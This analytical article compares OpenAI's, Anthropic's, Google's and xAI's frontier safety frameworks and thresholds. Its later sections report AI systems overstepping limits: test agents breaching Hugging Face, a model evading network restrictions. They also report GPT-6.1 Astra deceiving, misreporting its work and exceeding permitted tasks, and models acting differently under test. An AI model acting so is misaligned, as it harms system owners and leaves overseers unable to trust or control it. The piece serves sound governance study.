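OpenAI and Anthropic use numbers in their thresholds for AI research. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is either a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation, or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and make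 training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. A tripling would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress at a steady pace doesn't count, even if AI is compensating for a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

xAI has used numerical pass marks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from 2025, quotes two from the company's first full framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In its December 2025 edition, xAI (2025) again promised quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control. In the June 2026 edition, xAI (2026) sorts model behaviour into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such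 as deceiving users, and abilities that people can use for good or harm, such as hacking.

### Biological weapons in four frameworks

| Company and level | What the model does | Baseline for comparison | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
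| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None given for this level | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant harm | A world without generative AI | An assessment of residual risk |
| Google, critical | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | The same assessment, plus a safety case |
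| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None given for this level | Protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 | The same protections over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
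| xAI, 2025 pass mark for misuse | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | None given in the pass mark | The model fails the criterion for release |

A model can exceed one developer's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model helps a chemistry graduate make a known poison that could kill 200 people. The model seems to reach OpenAI's High level, which depends on whether a novice can create a known threat. If Google doesn't count 200 deaths as severe, the model reaches only Google's tracked level.

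Google's level is also harder to test. OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels by the help a model gives a person, which researchers could in principle measure in a trial. Google's definition includes the resulting harm, so its staff need a risk model as well as a test to decide whether a model has reached the level.

xAI's pass mark measures how often a model gives an answer it should have refused. A very capable model that refuses reliably would pass, and a harmless one that tries to answer everything would fail.

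OpenAI's legal documents show how loose the connection can be between a capability limit and an amount of harm. The company publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU rules. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The "thousands" of deaths in the Preparedness Framework is at least 20 times higher, and the financial loss there is at least 100 times higher. Yet the top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in the *Frontier Governance Framework* have the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had derived its capability limits from amounts of harm, such different amounts should have produced different limits, unless it thinks that any attack of this kind would exceed both.

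### From a capability to an unacceptable risk

The companies' frameworks don't set out the argument about biological weapons step by step, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. A lack of expertise is what stops most people who want to make such a weapon.
2. A model at the threshold supplies enough of that expertise.
3. Some people want to carry out an attack and would use the model.
4. Some of them would succeed, and the attack would cause deaths on a catastrophic scale.
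5. Without safeguards, the added risk is more than society should accept.

Anthropic calls scarce expertise the primary barrier to novel weapons. This is an expert judgement, and it may be less true of known weapons. The eight-week laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill also holds people back. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI puts more weight on the need for fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge. It studies nuclear risk but sets no High or Critical level for it.

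Researchers have the most evidence on whether models supply the expertise, but computer-based and laboratory trials have produced conflicting results. Anthropic (2026), explaining the rewrite of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high. Longer studies finish too late to resolve this uncertainty.

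Developers' justifications for their thresholds mostly omit how many people would attempt an attack. OpenAI asserts that a High model would significantly increase the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks, but gives no figure for either. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 2,000 people. If ten groups a year try, the model adds 20 expected deaths a year. If one group tries every ten years, the same model with the same test results adds 0.2.

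Natural pandemics are good evidence that a pathogen can kill millions. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its yardstick for novel weapons, and OpenAI mentions millions of deaths in describing its Critical level. Whether people with AI help could produce and spread such a pathogen is again a matter of expert judgement. The last premise is a value judgement that the companies leave almost entirely unstated. They describe the harm they fear but don't say how probable it must be to be unacceptable.

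The harm from cyberattacks depends heavily on how well defenders respond. OpenAI is concerned that automation could upset the balance between attack and defence, while Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model, so it recommends only moderate security for models at its cyber level. Neither company's framework includes data to support its view.

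The arguments about AI research have even less evidence behind them. OpenAI reasons that much faster progress could create new risks before its staff can detect and control them. Anthropic adds that all the other dangers could then also develop very quickly. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has observed such an acceleration, and developers can only guess how well oversight would cope.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's argument about sabotage by AI systems in more detail, dividing it into eight numbered claims. Several use phrases like "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, a premise that risk assessments usually leave unstated. Listing the claims separately at least lets readers identify which one to challenge. The report also includes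 Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is Anthropic's own AI, so this raises the same circularity problem as using simulated experts.

xAI's pass marks leave out most of the argument. To get from a 1-in-20 answer rate to safety, a reader has to assume that the test questions resemble real attackers' requests and that attackers give up when the model refuses. If every rephrasing of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a 51% chance of success after 14 attempts and a 90% chance after 45. An average can also hide a gap. If 4% of the test questions concern one pathogen, a model could answer all of those, refuse everything else and still pass.

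The critic ailabwatch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies in 49% of cases would pass, and one that never lies on the test might still behave dangerously with real power. xAI also didn't treat the limit as firm. It said one coding model's MASK results posed no serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, although the published criterion had no such exception.

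### How much risk the companies accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk-management standards in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It uses an earlier risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues as its benchmark.

A checklist this detailed makes it easier to see what a company has left out. But a weighted total can treat unlike things as interchangeable. For example, good marks for internal governance could offset a missing acceptance criterion, even though a company without that criterion has no limit to compare its risks with.

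Aviation regulators set a numerical limit of one in a billion, whereas AI developers describe acceptable risk in words. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google requires residual risk to be at "an acceptable level". Anthropic wants developers to argue that small groups of users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A risk threshold needs to specify both how severe a harm is and how often it can be allowed to happen, and OpenAI has defined only the severity.

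Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing. It judges whether safeguards are adequate partly by whether they are proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". That is a reasonable aim, but people who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about whether its risk is acceptable.

### The case for limiting capabilities

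The industry defends capability thresholds by arguing that developers can measure what a model does, while nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A capability threshold also lets a company act before anyone is hurt.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure it. The harm must also be plausible, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. These conditions keep the list short and specific, but OpenAI studies dangers that are hard to measure without giving them a High or Critical level. For example, it sets no such level for a model's ability to behave differently during safety tests, even though that ability would undermine its measurements of every other danger.

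A developer's choice of criteria affects whether its framework covers political persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Google has a critical level for large-scale manipulation, but calls it exploratory. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes manipulation, but OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

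Critics can reply that thresholds often can't be measured the way test scores can. A company can count how many biology questions a model answers, but it must then judge whether that score amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice. Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company acknowledged in a later stock-market filing that it hadn't always noticed promptly when model development sped up.

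In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test models often enough to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power before they reached a dangerous level. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could predict precisely how large the buffer should be. This was more honest than keeping a number it couldn't justify, but it made the policy harder for outsiders to check.

Setting a capability threshold also requires estimating risk. A company that sets the threshold at helping novices cause harm has already judged roughly how many novices would try and how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues want companies to make that judgement explicit. A company could answer that rough judgements are good enough for deciding when to add protection. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

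Applying safeguards before confirming that they are needed works best when they impose little burden. Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in May 2025 while it was still unsure that they were necessary, and found the burden reasonable, so a false alarm would have done little harm. If the required response were to stop development for a year, the company would want much better evidence that a model had reached the threshold, and current tests can't provide it.

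### From absolute to marginal risk

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This limit on absolute risk applied regardless of what other companies did. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

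Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The requirement to stay more protective prevents the simplest race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could cite the other as a reason to become the less protective of the two. But one careless developer would allow all the others to lower their protections almost to its level.

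Google treats competitors as one consideration among several. When it assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether a similarly capable public model has few protections, in which case its own release would probably add little risk. It may also accept weaker security if that level matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google reasons that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

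In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3, which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain its existing protections and expects to meet its recommendation to the industry. For fully automated AI research, the recommendation includes security that could withstand very capable state attackers. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own development, but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended level.

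The new policy also includes a roadmap of public goals that aren't hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to find ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it.

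If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the risk report. When the company relies on marginal risk and considers the industry's overall risk high, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public.

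### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so pausing its own development to add protections while others continued could make the world more dangerous. It says the least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy.

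Suppose two developers release models without costly safeguards, and criminals use them to cause $100 million in losses a year. If only one developer adds safeguards, most of the criminals switch to the other's model, and losses fall to $95 million. If both add them, losses fall to $10 million. A developer that acts alone therefore pays the full cost of its safeguards to prevent $5 million in losses, when the two together would prevent $90 million. Anthropic would conclude that it should work towards an agreement or a law rather than bind itself to act alone.

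The argument also assumes that competitors are close enough to carry on if one company pauses, and that the pause would not persuade them or their governments to act. The benefits of staying in front must also exceed the risk that the company's own models add, including any pressure they put on competitors to move faster. Anthropic judges these benefits itself and has a large commercial interest in the conclusion. It acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

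A single company may be unable to provide some protections alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. Anthropic says it could have nominally kept its old promise by defining the required safeguards weakly, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. The limits on what one company can secure are a good reason not to promise perfect security, but a weaker reason to give up a promise to pause, because a company can stop training a model without anyone's help.

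Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, accused Anthropic in 2026 of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider list of criticisms. Amodei pointed to decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology requests aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. Zvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but outsiders can't rely on it to make similar decisions in the future the way they could if it had promised to.

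Anthropic also argues that it always described the policy as a living document and changed it openly before reaching the higher levels. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right. So "broke a promise" may be too strong if it means that Anthropic ignored a rule while the rule was in force. But an if-then commitment is meant to settle a decision before competition makes it harder to make. A company that removes the commitment because competition has made it hard to keep loses most of that benefit, even if it follows its own amendment procedure.

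Anthropic still makes two conditional commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model past its automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Both commitments are narrow, because the first does not apply when a competitor is close, and the second does not apply when even one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument. Anthropic said in its November 2026 filing that none of its models had yet passed the threshold, that a future one might do so soon, and that it was considering another update to the policy.

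### How small additions become a large total

The two-developer example also shows the problem with relying on marginal risk. When neither company has safeguards, each can truthfully report that its own lack of them adds only $5 million in losses, because criminals would otherwise use the other model. These figures add up to $10 million, but together the companies could prevent $90 million in losses. Each company's excuse depends on the other also lacking safeguards, so neither takes responsibility for most of the harm.

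Risk can also build up if companies keep updating the baseline. Suppose each release can add at most $10 million a year in expected losses compared with the models already available. Six releases that each add $9 million would all be within the limit, but together they would raise expected losses by $54 million a year.

Companies have partly guarded against this by fixing the baseline in their capability thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, so earlier releases can't make a new model look less capable. But their rules on competitors let today's models affect how much protection is enough. A model can therefore exceed a capability threshold by a wide margin and still need few safeguards, because another dangerous model is already available.

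A defender of marginal risk would reply that ignoring other models wastes effort. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model without safeguards, strict controls on a new one inconvenience honest users and stop very few criminals. This is often true of a single release. But no single company has to answer for the combined risk from all models, so regulators also have a reason to limit that.

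Anthropic tries to keep the total risk visible by assessing absolute risk in its reports, and it has promised to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. Publishing the assessment doesn't oblige anyone to reduce the risk. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

OpenAI also proposed common limits in late 2026. Under the proposal, described in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. One aim is to keep careful companies from losing out commercially. If all serious competitors had to follow the same rule, none could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others.

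## How developers decide that a model has reached a threshold, and what they do next

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. Testing this directly would mean letting a model attack systems such as power grids and hospitals. Developers instead give the model substitute tasks, then judge whether success at them shows the ability the threshold describes.

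### From a written threshold to a test result

In the summer of 2026, while preparing to release a model called Astra, OpenAI tested it on substitute tasks. One was ExploitBench, in which a model writes working attacks on software flaws that are already public. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%. A far stronger model would get the same score, so the result put no upper limit on Astra's ability. Astra might also have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed that summer, in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

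Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra was Critical. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published examples come from only a few, so people had to judge whether Astra met it.

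A model can also score low on a test because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. Before developers trust a low score, they try to raise it with better instructions, extra tools, more attempts and further training, and they remove safeguards that would make the model refuse. For example, OpenAI's published results for Astra come from the version it offers for defensive security work rather than the ordinary one.

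Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also required testers to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after outsiders had added the enhancements one could reasonably expect. Anthropic would consider a full retest when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of such enhancements had accumulated. It counted months because it had no way to measure how much the enhancements added.

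An early-warning level is an easier milestone that a model is expected to reach before the threshold. For its two thresholds on automated AI research, Anthropic used the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model couldn't do these tasks, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. Once a model could, the company would begin the full tests and aim to have stronger security nearly ready. This approach avoids a lot of testing, but it works only if no model gains the dangerous ability before reaching the milestone.

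Tests lose precision when models start to solve the hardest tasks in them. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer, and in early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks the model couldn't do. If a company had set a limit at 40 hours, this result couldn't have shown the model was below it.

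Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's scores for misbehaviour in automated tests fell from 3.19 for its smaller Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests makes the decline harder to interpret. The lower scores may mean that the larger models behave better or that they are better at recognising tests.

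### A margin for measurement error

Suppose a developer thinks danger begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of attack tasks, and it tests a model whose true success rate is exactly 60%. The measured score varies between runs. If the errors follow a bell curve, the model scores below 60% half the time, and a developer that acts only on scores of 60% or higher would not act in those cases.

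To cut that chance to 5%, the developer has to act at a lower score. On a bell curve, 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. If the standard deviation of the measurement error is 8 points, the developer should act at:

60 − 1.645 × 8 ≈ 47

A model with a true success rate of 70% would then score below the trigger only about twice in a thousand tests. False alarms would be more common, though. A model with a true rate of 40%, well short of the danger level, would set off the trigger about one time in five. If the errors are independent, repeating the test four times and averaging the scores halves the standard deviation to 4 points, so the developer can set the trigger at 53%.

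The calculation assumes that the test is right on average. If the testers fail to draw out the model's full ability and the scores come out 10 points too low, the chance of missing a model whose true score is 60% rises from 5% to about 35%. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run has the same fault. Models can also improve between tests, so if the developer expects a gain of 5 points before the next test, it should lower the trigger by another 5 points, to about 42%.

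None of this resolves whether 60% is the right limit. If danger actually began at 45%, a model at exactly that level would score below the 47% trigger about 59% of the time, and the developer would release it as usual, believing it had left a margin.

The developer could try to allow for this doubt as well. If it treats its estimate of the danger level as having a standard deviation of 15 points, independent of the measurement error, the two combine to √(8² + 15²) = 17 points. To keep the chance of missing a model at the true danger level to 5%, it would have to act at:

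60 − 1.645 × 17 ≈ 32

A perfect test would raise this trigger only to about 35%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the score at which danger begins. The developer can measure the test's 8 points of uncertainty by repeating the test, but the 15 points for where danger begins are a guess. To measure those, it would need to know how often models with various scores had led to catastrophes.

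### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

With an 8-point standard deviation, a score below 47% is good evidence that a model is under the 60% limit, and a score above 73% is good evidence that it is over. A score between 47% and 73% isn't good evidence either way. A developer that requires proof of danger would treat every model in this range as safe, while a developer that requires proof of safety would treat them all as dangerous.

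Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. This rule, often called the "cannot rule out" rule, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model with ordinary protections.

Anthropic first applied the rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. All its earlier models had needed only the protections it called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which can stop most opportunistic attackers. The policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security against criminals and other non-state attackers who try to steal the model's weights.

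Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, but it did not claim that Opus 4 had reached it. In Anthropic's small trial, participants who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon got more help from Opus 4 than from Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day under ASL-2. Each group had so few people that the trial could hardly show exactly where between the two models the danger began.

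The new protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons during a conversation. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers, so that a thief would need much longer to copy the model's weights. The policy required a second assessment of whether the model needed the still stronger ASL-4 protections, and Anthropic concluded that it didn't.

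The rule let Anthropic take a fairly cheap precaution without first settling an argument about biology. But it also meant the company never had to find out whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. For each later model, Anthropic has to show that the next level of protections, ASL-4, is unnecessary, using tests that may be no better at settling the question. The ASL-4 protections cost far more, and the company judges its own evidence about whether it needs them.

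### Harm before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A limit on deployment couldn't have prevented this, because it happened during testing. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating.

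Constantin reports that OpenAI had no monitoring in place for the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. From retrospective tests, OpenAI judged that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Those safeguards were stronger than the ones on the unreleased model, even though that model was more capable.

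Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI spent a few days internally testing Astra, a model that was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all uses in which Astra could use software tools to act.

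OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further pauses, which the company attributed to the breach and the first evidence about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller experiments continued under tighter controls.

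The new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. When it raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which applies the same "cannot rule out" rule to a single alert instead of a whole model.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later it designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems screen conversations for misuse, and accounts that seem risky face stricter limits.

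OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its permitted task. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. The tests covered different situations, so the results may both be right, but together they support release less strongly than OpenAI's result alone.

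OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the first warning. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026) and planned to extend access later for defensive work. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find a safe way to release Astra, because it sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026).

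The decision about capability was easier to follow than the decision about safeguards. OpenAI had published a definition of Critical and could point to specific attacks that met part of it. To judge whether the safeguards were sufficient for release, it had only the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When the company adopted this wording in 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but the framework gives no reason why 91.5% is enough and 85% would not have been. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

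### GPT-6.1 Astra and the framework rewrite

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do.

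The faults may have come partly from the model's improved persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at working through obstacles instead of giving up on a hard task. That persistence can also lead a model to continue when it should ask for permission. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest level in the framework, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra for failing an internal standard of behaviour. The framework has no High or Critical level for deception or for exceeding permission. These decisions were probably right, since a capable model that respects its limits can be safer than one that doesn't. But outsiders don't know what Jain's standard required, so they can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of it or whether OpenAI will use the same standard next time.

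OpenAI had already announced in August that its framework needed to change. Free Press Journal notes that the decision came as models approached or crossed limits the company had first outlined in 2023. Changing the rules at that moment naturally attracts suspicion, but the breach had shown a real gap in a framework that concentrated on release, and the first changes made OpenAI's work slower and more expensive. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before each of three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to the public. The company had also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training and had begun to write safety cases.

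The new controls did not work perfectly at first. On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, and built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

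Critical is also the top level of the framework, so a later model could be far better at cyberattacks than Astra without crossing another cyber threshold. OpenAI would then need a higher level or a different kind of limit.

### A shared limit based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the main first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Averaged over *N* tokens, the result is:

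log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower number means better predictions. On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With the natural logarithm shown here, a score of 0.99 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

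Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* and argued that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

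Perplexity has a clear advantage over tests that models quickly master, because researchers have tracked it from GPT-2 to the present. It may also be better than a limit on training compute. In Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus argues this because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan's figures support the argument. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less.

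Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objected to perplexity as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. He compared the perplexity of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of ability, which combines many tests of finished models:

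| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so he would combine it with other measurements. He sees it as a measure of the raw ability that later training draws out. But a developer can't know how much of that ability later training will draw out, so a limit on perplexity would need a margin for that as well.

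Kaplan also warns that a measure becomes easier to manipulate once it is a limit. A developer could change its data or methods to get a worse perplexity score without making the finished model less capable. And if only pretraining is limited, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning. When the tasks in that training are flawed, a model can learn to get high scores by cheating, which is one of the behaviours the limit is meant to guard against.

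Perplexity scores are also hard to compare because developers test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Infocom, a Greek technology site, points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, and that as models approach it, small improvements in perplexity may bring larger gains in ability. A safety margin of 0.02 could then become far too small in two years, even if it is generous today.

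The hardest question is where to put the limit. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that cyber and mathematical abilities would appear at the scores where they did, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be even harder to justify with a risk model than a limit on cyberattack skills. It could still be useful as a point where all developers agree to stop and check whether monitoring works, even if it doesn't mark exactly where danger begins.

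Kaplan would rather use several measures, according to IT之家. Developers would test finished models for general ability and for skill at evading monitors, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and have outside auditors based at their companies. They would also wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined how some of this could become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and government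 agencies or authorised testers could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were not good enough.

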